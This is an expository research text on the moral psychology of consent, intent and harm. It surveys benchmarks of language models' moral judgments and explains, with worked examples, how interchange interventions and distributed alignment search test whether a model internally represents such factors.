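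People's judgments of consent also depend on whether the person agreeing is capable of making the decision. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked whether people must decide well to give valid consent or only be capable of doing so. In one scenario, Marvin agrees to elective ankle surgery after thinking it through carefully, without bothering to think it through although he could, or while incapable of weighing the choice. Across this story and parallel ones about sex and a police search, the 364 participants gave average consent ratings of 5.98, 6.38 and 4.78 out of 7, respectively. Agreeing without bothering to think did not lower consent ratings, although participants were less inclined to call it the right choice (4.19, against 5.05 after careful thought).

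Ratings for the incapable agent stayed above the midpoint of 4, so incapacity weakened consent without removing it. A second experiment with 384 people used more concrete failures, such as giving in to peer pressure or relying on a superstition. Participants now read that surgery was the right choice for the careful Marvin and the wrong one for the careless and incapable Marvins. Consent ratings averaged 6.15 when he decided carefully, 5.93 when he could have but didn't, and 5.21 when he was incapable of it. The evidence that the first two ratings are equal was weak.

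These results suggest a control for interchange interventions on consent. If a model represents consent as people do, copying the consent value from the version where Marvin decides carelessly into the one where he decides carefully should hardly change the verdict. A large change would suggest that the copied state encodes a judgment about the quality of his decision.

### Consensual acts that people condemn

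Consent doesn't always prevent condemnation. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy asked students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, by mutual agreement and with contraception, and are no worse off for it. Many students said this was wrong. When the interviewer countered their reasons with details from the story, some kept their judgment but could not justify it. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that condemnation can come from an intuition that has little to do with harm.

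Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward disputed this in 2014. If dyadic morality is right, people should see a victim even in an act that researchers have written to be harmless. In their experiments people did, particularly when they had to answer quickly. Even when told that nobody was hurt, readers may expect the siblings to regret it or the family to suffer.

A defender of Haidt can answer that people condemn the act first and then look for a victim to justify their condemnation. Gray and his colleagues take the effect of time pressure as evidence against this, since people in a hurry have little time to come up with justifications. But a quick sense of wrongness could still produce a quick impression of harm. The dispute is about which causes the other, and ratings of harm and wrongness alone cannot settle it.

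### Gate or perceived harm

There are two simple ways to add consent to a causal model. Let *V* be 1 if the affected person gave valid consent and 0 if not, and let *P* be the harm the judge perceives. *I* and *H* stand for intent and harm, as before. In the bicycle case, the harm is the taking itself. The weights are again illustrative.

In the **gate model**, consent acts directly on blame and leaves perceived harm alone:

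*P* = *H*

*B* = (1 − *V*) × (1 + 2*I*) × *P*

In the **perceived-harm model**, consent makes the act seem less harmful, and blame depends on how harmful it seems:

*P* = (1 − *V*) × *H*

*B* = (1 + 2*I*) × *P*

Both models assign a blame of 1 to an accidental injury, 3 to a deliberate one and 0 to one the injured person consented to. They wrongly assign 0 to a failed attempt, so they apply only to completed acts. Substituting *P* gives the same equation for *B* in both models, so they produce the same verdict whenever it follows from the text alone.

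Swapping consent does not distinguish the models either. In this example, the base is the unwanted piercing, with a blame of 3, and the source is the requested piercing. The table shows the blame each model predicts after a swap.

| Value copied from the requested piercing | Gate | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0 | 0 |
| Perceived harm | 3 | 0 |
| Consent, with perceived harm held at its value in the base | 0 | 3 |

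Swapping perceived harm distinguishes the two models. In the gate model, the needle does the same harm whether or not Ruth's brother asked for the piercing, so copying perceived harm from the requested piercing into the unwanted one changes nothing. In the perceived-harm model, the requested piercing has a perceived harm of 0, so copying that value removes the blame. The last row is a cross-check in which the experimenter copies in consent but keeps perceived harm at its value for the unwanted piercing. Consent can then affect blame only directly, which the gate model allows and the perceived-harm model doesn't.

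Sophia's surgery suits this test better than the piercing because she is unconscious in both versions. Her bill is also the same, although she might be angrier to learn of an operation she had refused. A brother who is pierced against his will is probably also frightened and upset, and that additional harm would make *P* differ between the two scenarios even if consent worked as a gate. Before swapping anything, the experimenter can ask the language model how much the patient was harmed. If its answers are the same with and without consent but its verdicts differ, that favors the view that consent works as a gate.

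Neither model explains why people condemn the siblings, since *V* is 1 and blame is therefore 0. The perceived-harm model can accommodate Gray's account if consent reduces *P* without bringing it to 0. The gate model cannot, because a closed gate blocks blame however much harm people perceive. Haidt's account needs a separate term for the broken taboo, which consent does not affect. An experimenter could distinguish these accounts in a language model by copying the perceived harm from a story in which the siblings go for a walk into the story in which they sleep together. The verdict should become much milder if the language model condemns the act because it seems harmful, and stay about the same if it responds to the taboo directly.

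### Language models on consent

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments on language models, including the three-way comparison of careful, careless and incapable agents. They dropped Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from the consent analysis because it gave no valid answers to the sexual scenarios. That left OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b, all now several generations old.

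All three models rated consent lower when a capable person agreed without thinking than when they thought it through, but human participants did not. The models were therefore closer to the philosophical view that valid consent requires a good decision process. Otherwise, they differed widely. GPT-4 averaged 6.18 out of 7 across all scenarios, compared with 5.70 for people, and rated consent well above the midpoint even for incapable agents. Almeida and colleagues suggest that it may have focused too much on the person's explicit agreement, a shortcut that Sommers's threat scenario could expose. Llama 2 averaged 2.22 and hardly accepted anyone's consent, even that of capable adults who had thought carefully.

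None of the three models' averages for the nine combinations of story and type of agent correlated significantly with the human averages. For GPT-4 the correlation was .58, compared with .96 in the replication of a study on deception. Nine averages are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the consent questions may also have been a problem. People answered the three questions fairly consistently, but the models were less consistent, Llama 2 least of all. Two of the questions were phrased negatively, so Llama 2's low average may partly reflect difficulty with the wording.

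More importantly for an interchange test, the experiment measured judgments of whether consent was valid, not whether valid consent made the act less wrong. A model could detect that Marvin consented without this affecting its verdict on the surgeon.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint on moral dumbfounding, measured the verdicts of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5) on taboo acts that cause no apparent harm but that people strongly condemn. The models judged much as people do, though slightly more leniently. Their ratings of how wrong an act was followed their ratings of how much it bothered them rather than how harmful it was. That pattern is closer to Haidt's account than to Gray's. But saying that an act is bothersome may be little more than another way of calling it wrong, in which case the two ratings would go together whatever produced them. The study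 also compared reactions to different taboo acts, whereas a test of consent needs the same act with and without it.

A second experiment in the preprint gave GPT-5 the ability to act on requests. The model consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when someone asked it to arrange them. It always refused in a control scenario with openly malicious intent. An interchange intervention that changes a model's verdict on a consensual act may therefore not change whether the model will help with it.

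## Scenario sets that vary one factor, and how models answer them

An experimenter can predict the result of a swap only if she knows the value of every factor in both scenarios. Most large collections of moral questions don't record these values. A dilemma posted on Reddit, for example, comes with other users' verdicts but no labels for what the poster intended or whether anyone consented. Real dilemmas also differ in many ways at once, and any of those differences could explain why a model judges two of them differently.

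Psychologists' stories, such as Cushman's about the sculpture class, avoid both problems. Researchers who study language models have either collected such stories from published experiments or generated new ones from a template.

### Stories from published experiments

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them the question is whether a person or event caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it is whether an action was morally permissible. Two experts labeled the factors in each story, and 25 people answered each question with yes or no. The moral stories have five factors with two values each:

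- whether the harm is a means to the agent's goal or a side effect
- whether the agent uses personal force, for example by pushing someone
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the agent benefits from the act or only other people do
- whether the agent intervenes on the source of the danger, such as a hijacked plane, or on the people it threatens

The list includes neither intent nor consent. The closest factor is whether the harm is a means to an end, because people judge harm to be more intentional when it serves a goal.

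To measure the effect of a factor, Nie and colleagues took the average share of "yes" answers for stories with one value of the factor and subtracted the average for stories with the other. This works well if the factors vary independently, but they may not in stories drawn from different papers. Suppose that inevitability has no effect, and that people are 20 percentage points more likely to permit a harm that is a side effect. If 8 of 10 stories with inevitable harm involve side effects but only 2 of 10 stories with avoidable harm do, the method yields an effect of 16 − 4 = 12 points for inevitability. Five factors with two values each make 32 combinations, so even if the 62 moral stories were spread evenly, each combination would have only about two.

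The study tested models from 2023 or earlier, so its results are dated. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but it matched them on only 41.9 per cent of the moral stories when the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". People were split on 29 of the 62 stories, so always answering "ambiguous" would have matched 47 per cent. GPT-4 did better on the stories where people mostly agreed. In random pairs of one permissible and one impermissible story from this group, it gave the permissible story the higher score about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

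People found harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in judging harm less permissible when it involved personal force. Nie and colleagues also gave an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, a few labeled examples and asked it to identify the factors in other stories. It was right 70.9 per cent of the time on the moral factors. A model can therefore often identify a factor that affects its verdicts differently from people's, much as a probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use in its answer.

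### Stories from a template

A template lets researchers vary the factors independently from the start. *Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, uses a causal diagram in which an action leads to something good and something harmful. The stories vary whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect, whether another cause would have brought it about anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, each with eight versions, which made 400 stories.

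Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to rate stories from ten of the scenarios. The severity of the harm strongly predicted whether people found an action permissible, but none of the three factors had a clear effect. The harms ranged from demolishing a historical building to killing a child, and that variation would hide a small difference between means and side effects. When the researchers controlled for the severity of the harm and the value of the benefit, inevitability had an effect. Severity could also confound swaps, because a hidden state copied from the child's story into the building's story would probably carry severity with it.

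In the group's follow-up, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), 80 people first rated how bad each harm and how good each benefit was, as a check that mild harms came with mild benefits. Another 100 people then judged only the mild stories, which gave 20 ratings for each of 80 versions. The table shows how much each factor changed their ratings, with the 95 per cent interval in parentheses.

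| Comparison | Permissibility | Judged intent |
|---|---|---|
| Means, compared with side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable, compared with inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act, compared with omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

The effects are small, but for means and avoidable harm they run in the expected direction. The paper reports no credible effect of acting rather than failing to act, although its interval for permissibility excludes zero. People found harmful acts slightly more permissible than omissions, the reverse of what the researchers predicted. Their explanation for the weak results is that an omission in these stories means not stopping a colleague, and that readers may assume someone else would do the same thing anyway.

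GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, both long since replaced, also rated harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end or could have been avoided. But they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating on the intent question. Asking a model directly what an agent intended may therefore be a poor way to learn what its verdict depends on.

The template separates the factors well but would cause problems in an interchange intervention. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but this would temporarily close it to the community. The versions in which the harm is a means contain the phrase "as a means to", so a model could respond to the phrase rather than the causal structure. The versions also differ in length, because an avoidable closure "would not happen" unless Noor acts, while an inevitable one "would still happen because of a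 city mandate for construction". GPT-4 also had trouble distinguishing means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers generated them separately, and the two versions may differ in other details.

Another check is to run published experiments on a model unchanged. When Almeida and colleagues repeated eight studies on models from 2023, GPT-4's answers came closest to people's overall, but the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. An experimenter can therefore expect a swap to shift a model's judgments in the same direction as people's, but not necessarily by the same amount.

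### Edits that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which the model's rating stays the same even though the meaning has changed. Besides the edits to the beard and elevator stories, they tried 28 other edits and compared the ratings of 374 Americans with those of four models on a scale from −4 to 4. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

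| Rater | Average change after the edit | Correlation between original and edited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | .54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | .89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | .80 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .83 |

In one story, a person campaigns to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners". Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" lowered the human rating from 2.60 to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini's rating only from 3.86 to 3.81. In another story, a person takes a shortcut on a marathon course to win. When the edit had the person simply run on the course, the human rating rose from −2.51 to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from −3.80 to −3.90.

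The researchers told both people and models that the odd wording was not a mistake, so the models are less likely to have taken it for typing errors. The results for the two Llama-based models are less clear. Their correlations between original and edited ratings did not differ significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests, although separate regression lines for people and each model still fitted better than a shared line. All four models are now old, and a newer one may do better.

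The edits don't isolate a single factor either. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" changes whether the prisoners deserve to be free, and changing a neighbor to a mosquito changes who the victim is. If a model misses the change, its rating reveals an error but not which factor the model failed to use.

### Context, tone and presentation

More recent studies add information to a dilemma instead of changing the meaning of a sentence. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The relational variation replaces a stranger with someone close, for example by making the hostages your family. The emotional variation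 adds a vivid description of suffering, such as "terrified screams". The consequentialist variation states a benefit of breaking the rule, such as "to prevent greater loss of life".

They tested 22 models, from small open ones to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, with three question forms and both answer orders. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, whether or not they were inclined to break it in the original dilemma. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

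A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models'. People shifted most when the story involved someone close (12.2 points), followed by emotional descriptions (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). On average, the models shifted most for explicit benefits and least for close relationships.

Models that agreed more with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their judgments as people did. Among the six models in the published comparison, OpenHermes 2.5 had the lowest agreement on the original dilemmas (0.35) but the highest correlation with human shifts for emotional descriptions (.61). Llama 3.1 70B agreed more often (0.45), but its correlation for emotional descriptions was −.12. Each correlation is based on at most 20 dilemmas, so it has to reach about .45 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 3 of the 18 do. The data are thus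 better evidence that the average shifts differ than that any one model resembles people.

Vivid suffering is hard to classify because it may be a cue or a factor. If the reader learns from the screams that the hostages are in more pain than the original dilemma suggested, there is more harm to prevent, and a judge who cares about harm should respond. If the suffering was already obvious, the same words add only emotional tone.

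Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested tone on its own. They collected 60 texts and images unrelated to the moral questions, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The texts described things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed each text before a moral question, often with the word "Later" in between to separate the two events.

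Unpleasant texts generally made the models less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule. In the clearest dilemmas, where one action is obviously better, the probability that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B would choose it fell by more than 30 percentage points on average compared with no text. Compared with a neutral text, the largest average fall in any model was a little over 10 points, so much of the effect on Llama came from having any extra text before the question. When the models judged other people's everyday actions instead, unpleasant texts raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by more than 20 points compared with no text, and by more than 15 compared with neutral texts. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on those questions. The other three models are small, so the results are a better guide to the open models that researchers often patch than to the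 strongest models.

Models' verdicts also depend on how a story is told and how the question is asked. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail such as the weather changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were asked the same question again (4 to 13 per cent). Retelling the dilemmas from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Changing the instructions had the largest effect. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, left only 67.6 per cent of verdicts in agreement. An experimenter therefore has to keep the question and the point of view fixed across base and source, or the swap may carry over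 a difference in how the story was told or the question asked.

### Verdicts that look principled

A model's verdicts can match a moral principle even when something else produces them. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. With no further guidance, nine of the models made choices that best fitted a ranking that puts avoiding direct harm to a person above minimizing total harm.

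The researchers then told the models to rank outcomes by how many people they harm. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. All ten models pulled the lever in over 90 per cent of runs. When saving the five meant pushing a bystander onto the track, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of their runs, although the instructions and the numbers were the same. The models stopped complying altogether when they had to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs.

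Singh and colleagues conclude that safety training taught the models to avoid answers that resemble harm, and that this avoidance only looks like a principle. But someone with a principled objection to killing would also refuse the instruction, and people generally object more to pushing the bystander than to pulling the lever. The push differs from the lever in at least two ways, since it requires physical contact and makes the victim's death a means of stopping the trolley. The models may be responding to one of those factors, to the violent wording, or to a famous example that appears many times in their training text. CORDA also includes no human participants, so it can't show whether the models' pattern differs from the human one.

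Singh and colleagues counted a refusal as a choice to do nothing, which is reasonable for a system that someone might rely on for a decision. But a refusal to discuss a dilemma is weak evidence about how a model judges it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19 per cent of the prompts.

The models' explanations don't settle the matter. In one dilemma, Cohere's Command-R 7B had to treat harm to humans as worse than harm to robots. It chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, and explained that human life came first because the robots could help in future rescues.

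Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues compared verdicts and stated reasons more systematically in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). People and models judged 500 short moral questions and, for some questions, also chose the principles behind their answers from a list of ten, including harm, justice and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as most people on 88 to 89 per cent of the questions.

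The reasons matched less well. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of principles by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If one person chooses harm and respect and another chooses only harm, the overlap is 1/2. For questions of everyday morality, the average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between one person and another, and 0.69 among the three strongest models. The gap between people and models is therefore modest, and the clearest difference is that the models' reasons are more uniform. Machidon and colleagues also caution that a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

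### Requirements for scenario pairs

To test intent, harm and consent together, an experimenter needs stories in which any of them can change without the others. This short template allows that:

*Ruth's brother agreed / refused to spar with her. She aimed at his nose / the bag. Her punch broke / missed his nose.*

Choosing one option each time gives eight scenarios. The additive equation with the consent gate in front of it is *B* = (1 − *V*) × (2*I* + *H*), where *V*, *I* and *H* stand for consent, intent and harm as before:

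| Ruth's aim | Result | Blame if he refused | Blame if he agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag | Missed his nose | 0 | 0 |
| The bag | Broke his nose | 1 | 0 |
| His nose | Missed his nose | 2 | 0 |
| His nose | Broke his nose | 3 | 0 |

The studies above suggest five requirements for a set like this. The table gives a good and a bad pair for each.

| Requirement | Good pair | Bad pair |
|---|---|---|
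| All combinations of factors | He refused, she aimed at his nose, and she missed. / He refused, she aimed at the bag, and she broke his nose. | He agreed, she aimed at the bag, and she missed. / He refused, she aimed at his nose, and she broke it. |
| Equal token length | "She aimed at his nose." / "She aimed at the bag." | "She hit him by accident." / "She hit him to get even for what he said at lunch." |
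| Several wordings for each value | "She aimed at his nose." / "She meant to hit him." | "Ruth aimed at his nose." / "Anna aimed at his nose." |
| Cue words crossed with factors | "She swung hard on purpose, aiming at the bag." / "She swung hard as usual, aiming at his nose." | "She hit him on purpose." / "She hit him by accident." |
| Correct answers without patching | The model calls the deliberate punch wrong and the accident acceptable. | The model calls both wrong. |

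**All combinations.** If a set contains only the two kinds of story in the bad pair, intent, harm and refusal always occur together, so the experimenter cannot tell their effects apart. A full set of all eight scenarios avoids this problem because each factor is present in half of them and varies independently of the other two.

Paired sentences need the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the tenth token might be "nose" in one and "lunch" in the other, and the patched state would end up in the wrong place. Models also split words into tokens differently, so a researcher has to count tokens separately for each model she tests. Short texts make this easier, and Liga and colleagues used 227 validated phrase pairs rather than full stories. Copying only the state at the last token avoids the alignment problem, but it can't show where in the text the model first works out the intent.

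Several wordings of the same intent help the experimenter check whether a swap has moved the intent or only a phrase. Both sentences in the table's good pair describe an intention to hit him, so exchanging their intent values should leave the verdict nearly unchanged. She can also use some wordings to locate the intent value and save others for testing. If the swap works only with the wordings she used to locate the value, she has probably found the phrase rather than the intent.

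**Crossed cues.** A cue has to appear equally often with both values of the factor it suggests. For consent, this means including sentences like "He refused to skip the match", where the brother wants to fight, and "He agreed to skip the match", where he doesn't. Tone needs the same treatment, and the distractors that Shaw and colleagues collected would work well if the experimenter put each of them before all eight scenarios. Each cue that can be present or absent doubles the number of versions, so three such cues turn eight scenarios into 64.

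Interchange interventions work best on scenarios the model answers correctly, meaning that its answers agree with the causal model and ideally with human ratings too. If the model gives both scenarios the same verdict before patching, a swap has no difference to transfer. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated campaigns for wrongfully and rightfully convicted prisoners almost identically, so a swap between them could hardly change its rating in the way people's ratings would suggest. Stories that divide people, like nearly half of the moral stories in MoCa, are poor candidates because they have no clear answer to predict.

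Dropping the scenarios that a model gets wrong can bring back the correlation between cue and factor that crossing them removed. Suppose a model condemns any punch described as "on purpose". It will wrongly condemn Ruth when she swings on purpose at a punching bag, and it may excuse her when she swings as usual at a man's nose. If researchers remove these failures, the phrase and the intent agree in every remaining scenario, so a model that relies on the phrase gets them all right. Researchers should therefore report the model's accuracy separately for each combination of cue and factor, and run the swaps only if enough correct cases remain in every combination.

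## How an interchange intervention is carried out and scored

With a balanced set of scenarios that the language model judges correctly, an experimenter can start swapping. Suppose she wants to know whether the model holds an internal value for Ruth's intent when Ruth throws a punch. She takes six steps:

1. **Fix the causal model.** Before patching anything, she writes down the equation *B* = (1 − *V*) × (2*I* + *H*), where *V*, *I* and *H* again stand for consent, intent and harm. She also decides that the verdict is "wrong" if *B* is 2 or more and "acceptable" if it is less.
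2. **Choose a base and a source.** In the base, Ruth's brother refused to spar, she aimed at the bag, and her punch broke his nose. In the source, he agreed to spar, she aimed at his nose, and she missed.
3. **Compute the predicted verdict.** The base has a blame of 1 and the source a blame of 0, so both are acceptable. Replacing the base's intent of 0 with the source's intent of 1 gives a blame of 3, which is wrong.
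4. **Run the source and store its state.** She runs the language model on the source and saves one hidden state.
5. **Run the base with that state written in.** She runs the model on the base with the saved state in place of its own at the matching token and layer.
6. **Compare.** The swap succeeds if the patched model answers "wrong".

This pair is a hard test because the model judges both scenarios "acceptable" when it reads them normally. If the saved state contains only the source's verdict, or everything about the source, the patched model should still answer "acceptable". It should answer "wrong" only if the swap transfers Ruth's aim, or a cue that goes with it, without her brother's agreement.

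### From one pair to a score

One success could be luck, so the experimenter repeats the last five steps on many pairs and computes the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ [ network's answer to *b* with the state from *s* = causal model's answer to *b* with the value from *s* ]

Here *b* is a base, *s* is a source and *n* is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

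Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to score by hand. It takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. To test whether *h*₁ holds the value of *x*₁, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping *x*₁ in the causal model turns the base into (1, 1), so the predicted answer is yes. In the network, *h*₁ from the source is 0.60 and *h*₂ from the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network answers no and the swap fails to match the prediction.

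Four bases and four sources make 16 pairs, and this is the only one that fails. The IIA is therefore 15/16, or 94 per cent, even though the guess is wrong. In 12 of the pairs, the causal model predicts that the swap leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who swapped nothing would score 75 per cent. The other four are informative pairs, where the predicted answer differs from the unpatched one. The swap succeeds on three of these, while swapping nothing succeeds on none. A poor alignment can score well on a set with few informative pairs, so the experimenter should report the score on those pairs separately.

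### What to copy and what to read

The experimenter also has to choose which layer and token to patch. She rarely knows this in advance, so she tries many combinations and keeps the best, which inflates the score. Suppose she tests all 960 hidden states of a 30-token scenario in Llama 3.1 8B on 50 pairs each, and the patched answers are no better than coin flips. The best state would still score around 70 per cent by luck if the results were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighboring states are similar. She should therefore choose the layer and token on one set of pairs and report the score on another.

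The next choice is how much of the state to copy. Copying all of it is simple, but tends to move the model's finished answer instead of the values that led to it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms inside language models, shows this with multiple-choice questions. Its causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. If the base's options are lettered A to D and the third is correct, while the source's are lettered P to S and the first is correct, then swapping in the source's position should make the model answer A, the letter of the base's first option, while swapping in its answer letter should make the model answer P.

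In Llama 3.1 8B, copying whole hidden states moved the answer letter on 100 per cent of pairs at the best layer, but the position on only 68 per cent. A whole-state swap between two stories about Ruth could likewise succeed in a late layer by carrying over a finished verdict, which would not show how the model reached it.

Finally, the experimenter can record either the model's preferred word or the difference between two words' scores. The difference is more useful when the base is Ruth's accident and the source is her failed attempt. The predicted verdict and the source's verdict are then both "wrong", so the experimenter can tell a transferred intent from a transferred verdict only by how harsh the judgment is.

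To use score differences, an experimenter needs an equation that predicts them in the model's own units. Mueller and colleagues fitted a linear equation of this kind for a task in which GPT-2 must work out which of two people received an apple. The equation predicts the difference between the two names' scores, and they measured how far the patched network's scores were from its predictions. An experimenter could likewise fit weights for intent, harm and consent to a model's unpatched verdicts and test the equation on the patched ones. This would test the model's own rule, and whether its weights resemble people's would be a separate question.

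### Distributed alignment search

The small network failed the test because both of its hidden units mix the two inputs. The value of *x*₁ is in there, but spread over *h*₁ and *h*₂. Rotating the pair of numbers by 20 degrees separates the inputs again:

*y*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂

*y*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂

Up to rounding, *y*₁ equals *x*₁ and *y*₂ equals *x*₂. The intervention now succeeds on the pair that failed earlier. The base has *y* = (0, 1) and the source has *y* = (1, 1), so copying *y*₁ from the source into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs yes. All 16 pairs succeed. The rotation only describes the network's state in different coordinates, so the network itself is unchanged.

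Here the rotation is easy to find because the weights are known and simple. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, nobody knows in advance which directions, if any, hold intent. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns them from examples. It starts with a random rotation, written as an orthogonal matrix *R*, and repeats the following steps over many pairs:

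1. Multiply the hidden states of the base and the source by *R*.
2. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of *R*, which returns it to the network's own coordinates.
4. Let the network finish its run from the new state.
5. Compute the loss, which measures how little probability the network gave to the causal model's predicted answer.
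6. Adjust *R* slightly to reduce the loss.

If *W* is the matrix made of the first *k* rows of *R*, the first three steps amount to one formula:

new state = base state + *W*ᵀ*W* × (source state − base state)

The product *W*ᵀ*W* keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the learned subspace. The swap leaves the base unchanged when *k* = 0 and copies the whole state when *k* = 4,096.

The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the causal model's predicted answer. If the causal model predicts "wrong" and the patched network gives that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The language model's weights stay fixed during this training, so DAS searches for a part of the model's state that already behaves as an intent value would, rather than teaching the model to use intent.

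Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes four objects as input and outputs whether the two pairs have the same relation. The answer for A, A, B, B is true because both pairs match, and the answer for A, B, C, C is false because only one does. People presumably judge each pair and then compare the results. DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate judgments with an IIA of 100 per cent, whereas the best search over groups of single units reached 60 per cent. A rival causal model, in which the network only stores the first object and computes everything else at the end, scored close to chance.

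They ran a similar test on BERT, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another when a single word changes, such as "taxi" to "car". DAS again reached 100 per cent, this time for a causal model with one variable for negation and one for whether the old word implies the new one. But they could split the second variable's subspace into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. BERT was storing both words there and had not yet computed the relation between them as a separate value. The same check on the network that compares pairs scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

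This check matters for moral judgment because a subspace that behaves like Ruth's intent could turn out to hold the words "aimed" and "nose". An experimenter can search inside the subspace in the same way before calling it an intent variable.

### Testing on new pairs

Because DAS trains *R* to produce the predicted answers, a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence. The scores just given for both networks come from training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. To test how much DAS can achieve by searching alone, Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at comparing pairs. In small networks, DAS could not raise the IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, although the network had learned nothing. Large language models also have large hidden states, so the experimenter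 needs to score the interventions on pairs that were not used to train *R*.

How Ruth divides the pairs determines what the test can detect. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations, divides its data in two ways. One split holds back some of the entities, so that the method trains on questions about Paris and is tested on the same questions about Tokyo. The other holds back some of the question templates. For Ruth, the first split would hold back stories, so that she trains on stories about punches and tests on stories about car doors. The second would hold back some wordings of the same intent, as advised earlier.

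### Boundless DAS

In DAS, the experimenter has to set *k*, the number of coordinates to swap. If *k* is too small, the swap may miss part of the variable, and trying every value from 1 to 4,096 would take far too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which avoids this search by learning the size of the subspace together with the rotation.

Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source. For a single variable, the weight of coordinate *i* is roughly

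*m*ᵢ = sigmoid((*c* − *i*)/*β*)

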